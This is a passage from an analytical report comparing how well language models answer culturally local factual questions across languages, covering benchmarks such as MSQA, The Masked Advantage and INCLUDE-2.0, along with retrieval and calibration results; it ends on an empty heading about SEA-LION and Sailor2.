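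Under this formula, guessing raises F whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F. A model with an F of 50, for example, raises its score by guessing when its chance of being right is more than a quarter. Training a model to maximise F would therefore produce one that gives many wrong answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the 21 models, so it graded its own answers. To check for bias, people graded 600 replies from three models in nine languages, none of them English or Chinese. Their grades matched Gemini's for 98.0% of all the replies, and for 98.0% of Gemini's own, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's and 97.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Grading bias is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of more than a few points.

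### Open and closed models

Twelve of the 21 models are closed and nine are open-weight. The table shows the strongest models of each kind and some of the weaker ones.

| Model | Correct (%) | No answer (%) | Wrong (%) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
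| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 50.9 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro (ByteDance) | 49.7 | 2.8 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| Doubao-2.0-Lite (ByteDance) | 38.3 | 1.9 | 59.8 | 38.6 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| GLM-5 | 41.0 | 5.0 | 53.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 39.6 | 3.8 | 56.6 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.0 | 6.8 | 54.2 | 40.4 |
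| Kimi K2.6 | 38.7 | 7.4 | 53.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9 | 10.1 | 64.9 | 26.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 |

This report counts Qwen3.5-Plus as open because its underlying weights are public, but the case is borderline. Qwen describes the model as the hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B, which anyone can download, with extra features such as built-in tools. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists the hosted version as closed.

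DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model, scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.5 and 17.9 below Gemini. It scored about the same as GPT-5.4 and Seed-2.1-Pro and slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7. These four are too close to rank, since in an earlier check of 15 models the 95% range was about 2.5 points either side of a model's score.

V4-Pro, an open model, beat several closed models, so these results don't support a general claim that open models know less about local culture than closed ones. Gemini, the best closed model, beat V4-Pro by a wide margin, but it also beat the other closed models by most of that margin, leading GPT-5.5 by 13.1 points. The open models other than V4-Pro, however, all scored 42 or less.

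The way the team adjusted difficulty may have exaggerated Gemini's lead. The team reviewed questions that GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao could answer, which probably removed some that newer models from the same developers could answer too. It used no Gemini or Claude model in that step, so V4-Pro's score may be a little low compared with Gemini's and Claude's.

Size explains part of the difference among the open models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts in English, while the base model of the much smaller V4-Flash scored 30.1%. The two trained on similar amounts of text (33 and 32 trillion tokens). But size is not enough by itself. Kimi K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and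 cap usage*, scored no better on MSQA than Qwen3.5-Plus, which has 397 billion.

### Japanese, Korean and Malay

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same overall F, but they are good at different languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 | 51.8 |
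| GPT-5.4 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 57.8 | 50.7 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 40.3 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.5 | 50.9 | 34.9 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| GLM-5 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 17.7 | 29.3 | 33.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8 | 40.9 | 16.4 | 27.7 | 35.2 |

V4-Pro led GPT-5.4 by 12.6 points in Chinese but trailed it by 13.9 in Korean. English and Chinese together make up 28% of the questions, which helps V4-Pro's overall score. V4-Pro averaged about 3 points below GPT-5.4 and 8 below GPT-5.5 across the other nine languages.

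Most of the other open models did much worse in Japanese and Korean. Kimi K2.6 was only 4 points behind GPT-5.5 in English, but 16.6 behind in Malay, 31.6 in Japanese and 34.7 in Korean. A Korean user who relied on the English results would think the two models were nearly equal. With just over 80 questions per language, a difference of 5 or even 10 points could be due to chance, but one of 30 points could not.

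Public weights are probably not the cause, since ByteDance's closed Seed-2.1-Pro scores almost the same as V4-Pro in all five languages. All nine open models also come from Chinese companies, which may have trained on less Japanese, Korean and Malay text than Google and OpenAI did. Open models from Google, Meta or Mistral might have shown a different pattern, but the main comparison includes none.

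Scores on other tests of factual knowledge did not predict these weaknesses. Among the models also tested on the English SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart, a reasoning version of Qwen3.5-Plus ranked second on both but eighth on MSQA. GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on the English test and third on MSQA.

In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the French questions to five small open models. The results are consistent with the idea that training text matters.

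| Model | Size as listed in *MSQA* | Correct (%) | Correct out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (French-oriented) | 1.7 billion | 13.10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.57 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 5.95 | 5 |
| Ministral 3B (from France's Mistral) | 3 billion | 19.05 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 22.62 | 19 |

CroissantLLM answered more than three times as many questions as the Qwen model of the same listed size, but the difference is only eight questions. The two models also differ in design and training method, and Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as a trend, not a controlled experiment. Even the best of these models got fewer than a quarter of the questions right, while GPT-5.5 had an F of 66.5 in French. French training may help a small model, but it evidently doesn't make up for the model's size.

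### Why Claude Opus 4.7 scored so low in Chinese and Thai

Claude Opus 4.7 had an F of 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese, 16.9 in Thai and 30.8 in Russian. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese, 51.0 in Thai and 59.0 in Russian. Chen and colleagues take the differences between Opus 4.7's scores as a sign of uneven cultural knowledge, but it seems unlikely that a newer model would have lost so much knowledge in three languages while improving in five others.

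A more likely explanation is that Opus 4.7 often did not answer. It left 38.8% of all questions unanswered, more than twice the share of any other model. *MSQA* reports this figure only for the whole test, but the F formula gives a rough estimate for each language. Across all languages, Opus 4.7 was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered. If it was equally accurate in Chinese, an F of 11.3 means that it left about 90% of the Chinese questions unanswered. The same calculation gives about 85% for Thai and 69% for Russian.

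These estimates fit the overall figure well. They account for about 280 of the roughly 413 questions that Opus 4.7 left unanswered in an average run. The rest amount to 18% of the questions in the other eight languages, about the same as Opus 4.6's overall rate of unanswered questions.

It is unclear why the model would refuse so often in these three languages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, it is more honest than Opus 4.6 on some measures. That could include admitting ignorance more often, but it would not explain why the languages differ. Non-Latin scripts would not explain it either, since the model improved in Japanese and Korean. Reading the replies would show whether the model was unsure, refused for some other reason or failed to produce a usable answer.

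DeepSeek-V4-Pro got more questions right than Opus 4.7, which more often gave no answer. But V4-Pro also gave wrong answers to 48.0% of the questions, compared with 21.7% for Opus 4.7, the lowest share of all 21 models. V4-Pro might therefore suit someone who checks every answer, while Opus 4.7 might be better for someone who would act on a wrong one. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off between two later models. Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

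### Confidence and repeated attempts

A wrong answer does less harm if the model warns that it is unsure. Chen and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into ten equal ranges of confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

error = sum over the ranges of (share of answers in the range) × |accuracy − average confidence|

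Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence, of which 40% are right, and 20 answers with 55% confidence, of which 45% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 10 = 46 points. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

Most models were overconfident. When their stated confidence was above 90%, they were usually right only 20% to 50% of the time. Even the smallest reported error, from GPT-5.2, was 34.1 points. The error was 56.8 for Doubao-2.0-Lite, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next.

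Some of the difference in error between models only reflects their accuracy. If two models report 95% confidence on every answer, the less accurate one will have the larger error. Accuracy in the main test can't fully explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 39.1, though. It got 67.9% of answers right there, so even reporting 100% confidence every time would have produced an error of about 32. It probably did worse in the confidence test, which used a different prompt.

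The team also asked models the same question up to 32 times. Best-of-N counts a question as correct if any attempt was right, while worst-of-N counts it as correct only if every attempt was. The gap between the two scores widened as the number of attempts grew.

That will happen with any model whose answers vary. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right each time, it has a 99.6% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts and a 0.4% chance of eight correct answers. The high best-of-N scores are of little use to someone who doesn't already know which answer is right. A user could ask several times and distrust answers that change, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, and the experiment did not measure how well this method works.

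### What web search added

A model that has not learned a local fact may be able to look it up. In retrieval, a program fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Chen and colleagues gave several models results from the same web search system, and also tried translating the questions into English.

| Question language | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
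| Original | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| English translation | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Search raised the score by 4.8 points in the original language. Translation alone raised it by 4.4, so a few of the facts were probably already in the models but hard to retrieve in the original language. Combining them was no better than using either one alone. If they had fixed different errors, the combined score should have been close to 30%. They may have helped mostly with the same questions, perhaps those about better-known subjects.

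Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-Lite by 4 to 5 points but left DeepSeek-V3.2 at 18.5%. Gemini could not be connected to the search system. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39.0% right in the main test, so the search experiment must have been set up differently, perhaps with harder questions or stricter scoring, and its scores are comparable only with one another.

Few of the answers seem easy to find in English. The team looked for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43, or 4.7%. Nearly all of MSQA would therefore count as region-embedded in INCLUDE-2.0's terms. The search may have missed some sources, though, and a model can sometimes recall in English what it learned from text in another language.

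Search has helped much more where good sources are easy to find. On *Chinese SimpleQA*, an older test of short factual questions in Chinese, retrieval reduced GPT-4o's lead over the small open model Qwen2.5-3B from 42.4 points to 9.3. There are many web pages in Chinese and well-developed search engines for finding them, whereas a fact about Murut burial customs may appear on only one poorly indexed page.

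### Supplying the right passage

Retrieval can fail because the search doesn't find the right page or because the model doesn't use the page properly. MSQA's search scores can't separate these two problems, but two other studies skipped the search and gave models the relevant text.

In Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Folklore*, the subject is Bengali.

The team collected 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia and used a language model to write a question about each one from its article. Six models then answered the questions with and without the article text.

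| Model | Without the passage (%) | With the passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | |
| GPT-4o | 38.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.1 | 73.6 |
| Mistral Saba | 29.6 | 78.9 |
| **Open-weight** | | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 27.0 | 85.6 |

Without the passage, GPT-4o and Gemini did best. With it, Llama matched GPT-4o, and Mistral Small went from last place to first. An open model with little knowledge of Bangladesh can apparently still answer questions well from a Bengali article about it.

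The gains are probably larger than a real user would see. The passage always contained the answer, because the question came from it. Some questions may also have been unclear without the passage, which would have lowered the scores in the first column. Chowdhury and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact term, and a model given the passage can copy the spelling from it.

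Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, also tested what happens when a model gets a page that covers the right subject but lacks the answer. They compared Cantonese Wikipedia articles with Mandarin ones on the same subjects, and Bavarian articles with German ones. Annotators then wrote 294 questions from the Cantonese articles and 178 from the Bavarian ones, about facts that appeared in the introduction of the local article but not in the introduction of the Mandarin or German one. The questions were in Mandarin or German. The table shows three of the six open models tested.

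| Model and source of the questions | No passage (%) | Mandarin or German introduction (%) | Cantonese or Bavarian introduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Cantonese | 7.8 | 9.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Cantonese | 14.6 | 18.4 | 85.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Cantonese | 20.4 | 32.7 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bavarian | 15.2 | 18.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Bavarian | 24.2 | 25.3 | 75.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Bavarian | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.6 |

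One question was about the name of the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance. The Bavarian article traces it to a song called "Koa Hiatamadl mog i net" ("I don't like shepherd girls"). Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly only when given the Bavarian text. Without a passage, it explained the name with a made-up Viennese phrase meaning "here we dance". With the German introduction, which doesn't explain the name, it answered that the dance was named after "hill girls".

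The local article helped models little if the part they were given didn't contain the answer. In a smaller set of questions, the answer was in the article but outside the introduction. For these questions, giving models the Cantonese introduction raised the similarity between their answers and the reference answers by at most about 3 points, compared with 24 to 33 points when the introduction contained the answer. All six models also scored slightly lower, by 0.6 to 4.5 points, when they got both introductions instead of only the local one.

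This helps to explain why web search did so little on MSQA. Let *s* be the share of questions for which a search finds the right passage, *a* the model's accuracy with that passage and *b* its accuracy with any other:

accuracy with search = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

For Llama 3.1 70B on the Cantonese questions, *a* is 85.0% and *b*, using the Mandarin introduction, is 18.4%. Accuracy would be about 52% if a search found the right passage half the time, and about 25% if it found it a tenth of the time. If MSQA's models could use a good passage equally well, their gain of 4.8 points would mean that the search found one for only about 8% of the questions. This estimate is rough because the models and questions were different, and several web pages are harder to use than one short paragraph. It still suggests that finding the text was the main problem.

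With the local introduction, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.4% of the Cantonese questions correctly, while the best of the six models answered only 20.4% correctly without any passage. This result is encouraging for a ministry or hospital that already has the right documents. An organisation with modest hardware may gain more from a well-organised collection of local documents than from a larger model.

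The Wikipedia results are less informative about local culture because only 36% of the Cantonese articles and 37% of the Bavarian ones were about the regions where people speak those languages. Others covered subjects such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect.

Retrieval also works only if someone has written the facts down. Bavarian Wikipedia has about 27,000 articles, compared with 3 million in German. Pei and colleagues looked at 497 Bavarian articles that were longer than their German counterparts and found that more than half were close to direct translations from German.

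## The Masked Advantage study: weak language or missing knowledge

When a model fails a Telugu question about Telugu weddings, asking again in English gives only a rough idea of whether it lacks the fact or the language, because asking in Telugu may have two opposite effects. Most models understand Telugu less well than English, which lowers their scores in Telugu. But they may also have learned about Telugu weddings from Telugu text, and recall the facts more easily when the question uses the same words. If the two effects cancel out, the scores in both languages are equal and neither effect is visible.

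*The Masked Advantage*, published in June 2026, tries to measure the two effects separately. The team, mostly at the École Polytechnique in France and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, tested 79 models in 13 languages besides English. Four are closed, 70 are general open-weight models, and the other five were adapted to a single language.

### Two kinds of question in two languages

The culturally agnostic questions are the 2,058 that Singh and colleagues identified in Global MMLU. The cultural questions come from regional exams and tests, including the original INCLUDE benchmark, and native speakers kept only those that require local knowledge. The cultural set has about 1,000 questions each in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but only 129 in Telugu, 75 in Polish and 73 in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these questions into English. Native speakers then rated each translation from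 1 to 3, and the team dropped any question whose translation scored below 3.

Every prompt for a cultural question named the country, in both languages, so the study doesn't test which country a model assumes when none is named. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by comparing how likely a model is to give the local answer when an English prompt names the country and when only the language of the question implies it.

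The team scored open models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, and closed models by the choice they wrote out. It dropped any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, because such a model might have been guessing.

### The item response model

Cultural and agnostic questions may differ in difficulty, so the team did not compare raw percentages. It used an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is:

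P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Each question has the same difficulty in every language. Each model has a separate ability for every combination of language and question type. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers.

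Because difficulty is the same in both languages, it cancels when one ability is subtracted from another. This gives three gaps:

agnostic gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on agnostic questions

cultural gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on cultural questions

access gap = cultural gap − agnostic gap

*The Masked Advantage* calls the gap on culturally agnostic questions GlobalGap. It is meant to measure language proficiency alone, since these questions need no local knowledge. The gap on cultural questions, LocalGap, combines proficiency with any advantage of asking about a place in its own language. The difference between the two, KnowledgeGap, should measure only that advantage.

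For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the fewest resources in the study, the average agnostic gap was −1.22 and the average cultural gap was −0.27. The access gap is therefore −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English. In Telugu or Nepali, its chance is σ(−1.22), or about 23%, if the question is agnostic, and σ(−0.27), or about 43%, if it is cultural. The model still does worse on the cultural question than in English, but the drop is much smaller than we would expect from its weak command of the language. If its chance in English is 80%, it falls to 54% for an agnostic question and 75% for a cultural one.

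In practice, the estimated abilities are little more than the raw scores on a different scale. Within each set of questions, accuracy and ability correlated at 0.996 on average. The method roughly amounts to converting each accuracy percentage to log-odds and subtracting.

### What the study found

The table groups the languages by how much text and other digital material exists for them. The team rounded each average separately, so in some rows subtracting the averages gives a result 0.01 away from the difference shown.

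| Languages | Agnostic gap | Cultural gap | Access gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

On agnostic questions, models did better in English than in any of the 13 local languages, even French (−0.37) and Chinese (−0.44). On cultural questions, they did better in the local language for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), but English was level or ahead for most of the others. The access gap was positive in 98% of the model-language pairs in the main comparison, which covers a representative selection of general models.

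Languages with more resources had a smaller disadvantage on agnostic questions, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 languages. The access gap showed no clear relation to resources.

The four closed models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered cultural questions better in the local language in most cases. They lost relatively little by switching from English, so the local advantage appeared in their uncorrected results too.

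Models also had larger access gaps in the language of their own region. Six Chinese models averaged +1.44 in Chinese, compared with +0.74 for all the others. Two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged +1.25 in Arabic, compared with +0.65, and three French models averaged +1.05 in French, compared with +0.75. Two pan-European models did not have larger gaps in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek. These groups are small. Both Emirati models come from Inception and all three French models from Mistral, so the results may reflect how those companies train their models more than where they are based.

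The Masked Advantage study concludes that when a model does worse in a local language, the cause is often weak proficiency and not missing cultural knowledge. The access gap cannot establish this, because it compares results in two languages and does not measure how much cultural knowledge a model has. For example, a model could answer 40% of cultural questions correctly in both Telugu and English, but 50% of agnostic questions in Telugu and 70% in English. Its access gap would be about +0.85, close to the real average for Telugu and Nepali, yet it would get most of the cultural questions wrong in either language. Better Telugu might help this model, but the gap does not show that the model has stored the missing answers.

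### Five models adapted to one language

If weak proficiency in a language is the main problem, further training in that language should help. The team tested five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. Each "change" column compares the adapted model with the general models' average in the same language.

| Model | Agnostic gap | Change | Cultural gap | Change | Access gap | Change |
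|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Krikri 8B (Greek) | −0.44 | +0.33 | +0.39 | +0.65 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B (Greek) | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B (Polish) | −0.41 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.64 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind (Persian) | −0.55 | +0.34 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B (Arabic) | −0.23 | +0.52 | +0.31 | +0.36 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

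All five models answered cultural questions better in their own language than in English and had a smaller proficiency disadvantage than the average general model. Only the Greek and Polish models also had a larger access gap. The team suggests that training added cultural knowledge to these two, while the Persian and Arabic models mainly improved their command of the language.

That is plausible, but this comparison can't confirm it. The baseline is an average of many general models, and a more useful one would be the model each developer started from. A gap can also shrink because a model got worse in English, which sometimes happens when developers train on a single language. The study reports only the gaps for these models, so readers can't tell whether this happened. The Polish result also depends on just 75 cultural questions. At a score of about 50%, an ability estimate based on that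 many questions has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance could easily account for part of a 0.40 change.

### Could translation explain the result?

A more serious problem with the design is that the agnostic questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on agnostic questions and the English score on cultural ones, and both errors increase the access gap.

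Let *L* be the true effect of weaker proficiency, *K* the true advantage of asking in the local language, and *t* the ability lost to translation, assumed equal in both directions. Then:

agnostic gap = *L* − *t*

cultural gap = *L* + *K* + *t*

access gap = *K* + 2*t*

The access gap averaged about 0.75 over the 13 languages. If *K* were zero, a translation loss of about 0.38 in each direction would produce the whole gap. A loss of that size would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 41%.

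Nine points is a large gap to attribute to translations that were checked. Native speakers rated between 0% (Telugu) and 7% (Nepali) of the English translations as poor, and the team removed those. On MultiLoKo, replacing human translation with Google Translate lowered the strongest models' scores by only 4 to 6 points. But the Masked Advantage team did not recheck the agnostic questions, and Global MMLU's translations range from professional work to unedited machine output. A faithful translation can also remove a helpful clue, for example by replacing the local name of a dish with a description. Translation therefore probably accounts for some of the access gap, though it is hard to say how much.

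The item response model also assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with 103 models and seven languages of Global MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. W ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 across subject areas and was higher in science and medicine than in other subjects. Much of the disagreement came from particular questions that became unusually hard or easy in translation. Such shifts may largely average out over the 2,058 agnostic questions, but a few could noticeably change a result based on 73 Japanese questions.

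Guessing could have a similar effect. The study's model has no term for it, which is why it can predict a 23% chance on a four-option question that random guessing would get right 25% of the time. Dhar and colleagues also fitted a fuller model with a guessing rate *c*. Leaving out its other extra term, which measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, it is:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(ability − difficulty)

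Suppose *c* is 25% and a model's weaker Telugu lowers its ability by exactly 1 on every question. Its chance of a correct answer might fall from 80% in English to 62.5% in Telugu on an easier, agnostic question, and from 45% to 34% on a harder, cultural one. Without a guessing term, these drops look like ability losses of 0.87 and 0.47, which gives an access gap of about +0.4 even though the model has no local advantage. This matters only if the cultural questions are harder, but the team gives that possibility as a reason for using an item response model. Excluding models that scored 35% or less removes only the worst cases.

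### A check with INCLUDE-2.0

*INCLUDE-2.0* largely avoids the translation problem because its agnostic and local questions both come from local exams, and GPT-5.5 translated both into English. Any translation loss that affects both types equally cancels out when they are compared. The table shows each model's accuracy in the original language minus its accuracy in English, in percentage points. These differences and the comparisons below the table are calculated from the published scores.

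| Model | Agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded | Embedded minus agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 | +6.4 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Gemma 4-31B | −1.2 | +2.1 | +6.0 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 | +9.8 |
| Qwen 3-32B | −7.3 | −9.9 | −2.0 | +5.3 |

Llama scored 10.1 points lower in the original language on agnostic questions, but nearly the same in both languages on embedded ones. Gemma scored slightly lower in the original language on agnostic questions and clearly higher on embedded ones. The last column is positive for all 23 models, ranging from 5.2 to 12.9 points. The pattern in *The Masked Advantage* therefore holds when both kinds of question start out in the local language.

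The advantage is limited to embedded facts. On anchored facts, which are easy to find in English, the models did no better in the original language than their agnostic results would predict (the average difference was −0.6 points). One would expect this if models recall a fact best in the language in which they learned it.

Guessing does not seem to explain the pattern either. With the 25% chance level subtracted from all scores, Llama's score in the original language was 76% of its English score on agnostic questions and 99% on embedded questions. For Gemma, the figures were 97% and 123%. Of the 23 models, only the small Llama 3.1-8B shows no local advantage by this measure.

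Translation could still explain part of the result, since GPT-5.5 may have translated the names of local dishes and customs less well than physics terms. A better test would use both agnostic and cultural questions, with some of each originally written in Telugu and some in English, and have people translate every question into the other language.

*INCLUDE-2.0* also reports its own comparison, which partly supports the opposite conclusion. Of the questions a model answered correctly in English, it measures the share the model got wrong in the original language. For 16 of 20 open models, this share was higher on regional questions than on agnostic ones, by up to 5.8 points. This suggests that some regional facts are harder to recall in the local language. But the measure leaves out facts that a model knows only in the local language, and it combines anchored and embedded facts with questions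 about local rules. Lucky guesses could also widen the gap. If regional questions are harder, more of the correct English answers to them will be lucky guesses, and a model that guessed correctly in English will usually guess wrong in the original language.

The Llama and Gemma results suggest different priorities for developers. Llama's 10-point loss on agnostic questions is mostly a language problem, and more text of almost any kind in those languages might reduce it. Gemma has little left to gain from such text, but it still got 43% of the embedded questions wrong in the original language, and many of those errors probably come from missing facts.

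### When English works better

Several studies have found that models answer cultural questions better in the local language. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models questions about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool. Scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. But scores on questions about Iran were about a point lower in Persian than in English. Lin and colleagues found that translating CulturALL prompts into English lowered one model configuration's accuracy by 8.1 points, to 36.4%.

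*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) often found the opposite. Its test, XNationQA, has 49,280 multiple-choice questions about nine countries in seven languages. The questions cover when wars began, when leaders were born, and where national parks and UNESCO sites are. Models usually scored highest in English, even on questions about countries where people mainly speak another language. On questions about national parks in all nine countries, GPT-4 scored 97.3% in English, 74.6% in Japanese and 60.0% in Chinese.

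The design of XNationQA favours English in two ways. Tanwar and colleagues took the items from lists on English Wikipedia, so most of the facts are region-anchored in INCLUDE-2.0's terms. They also wrote all the questions in English and then translated them with Google Translate and GPT-4, so any translation loss lowers the scores in other languages. The studies that favour local languages mostly translated in the other direction. XNationQA therefore does not contradict INCLUDE-2.0, which found no extra local advantage for anchored facts.

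XNationQA also shows that a model can know many facts that it can't use in every language. For each model, the team took the facts it knew in at least one language and calculated the share it knew in all seven. For UNESCO sites, the share was 63% for GPT-4, 14% for Llama 3 8B and 2% for Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Mixtral's share rose to 83% when the team counted only the languages well represented in its training. Mixtral evidently had many of these facts but could not use them in languages such as Hindi and Chinese. Most of the models are now old, and the problem was known before them. *X-FACTR* (2020) reported that almost half of the facts recalled by multilingual models of the time were recalled in only one language.

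### Knowledge that models do not express

A model may also have learned something about a culture and still fail to produce it in a language it handles well. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) studied this in 18 open models using mythology. They chose 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and recorded who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. This gave 270 entries, but they did not score four of them because the tradition has no figure in that role.

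The Masked Advantage study tested each model in three ways. In the first test, a simple classifier learned to identify a figure's tradition from the model's internal activity as the model read the figure's name and role. In the second, the model had to choose the right figure from the ten that fill the same role. In the third, it had to name the figure without any options.

| Model | Classifier correct (%) | Right choice from ten (%) | Named without options (%) |
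|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 69 | 95 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 86 | 86 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 88 | 74 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 79 | 20 | 9 |
| Average of 18 models | 79 | 67 | 26 |

In every model, the most common outcome was that the classifier identified the tradition but the model gave a wrong name. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models have the cultural knowledge but lose it when they turn their internal activity into words. They also replaced a model's internal activity for one tradition with its activity for another. This changed which name the model preferred, mostly in the last quarter of its layers.

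The classifier is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, because the classifier's input includes the name. Recognising that Väinämöinen sounds Finnish is much easier than recalling him when asked about a role, and a classifier that used only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time. The multiple-choice result is more convincing. Gemma picked the right figure 95% of the time but named it only 43% of the time, so it clearly had some knowledge it did not express. Even so, recognition usually requires less knowledge than recall. When a model got a figure wrong in all five wordings of a question, its five answers rarely began with the same word, which looks more like guessing than suppressing a known name.

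Models can also break cultural rules that they can identify. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B identified a taboo when asked about it but did not follow it when responding to a request. Training on more local text would not obviously fix this, since the models can already identify the taboo.

Asking in more than one language recovers some of the unexpressed knowledge. In the mythology study, English worked better for Greek and Egyptian figures, by 24 and 18 points, while Chinese and Finnish worked better for their own traditions, but only by 6 or 7 points. For comparison, two sets of English prompts about Mesopotamia differed by almost 4 points. When a correct answer to any prompt in either language counted as a success, the success rate was about 8 points higher than with the better single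 language, though a user would still have to work out which answer was right.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tried methods that do not require the user to choose. They argue that much of the gap between languages arises because a model's answers vary more outside the language in which it learned a fact. If so, the correct answer may be the most common one even when single attempts are unreliable. Combining several responses improved their measure of transfer between languages by up to 12 points, without further training.

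## SEA-LION and Sailor2: further training on Southeast Asian data

Asking a model several times, or in several languages, can only recover facts it has already learned. To add new ones, a developer can continue pretraining a finished open-weight model on text from one region. Two projects in Singapore have done this for Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national programme, makes SEA-LION, and Sea AI Lab leads Sailor2 with university and company partners.

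### The base models

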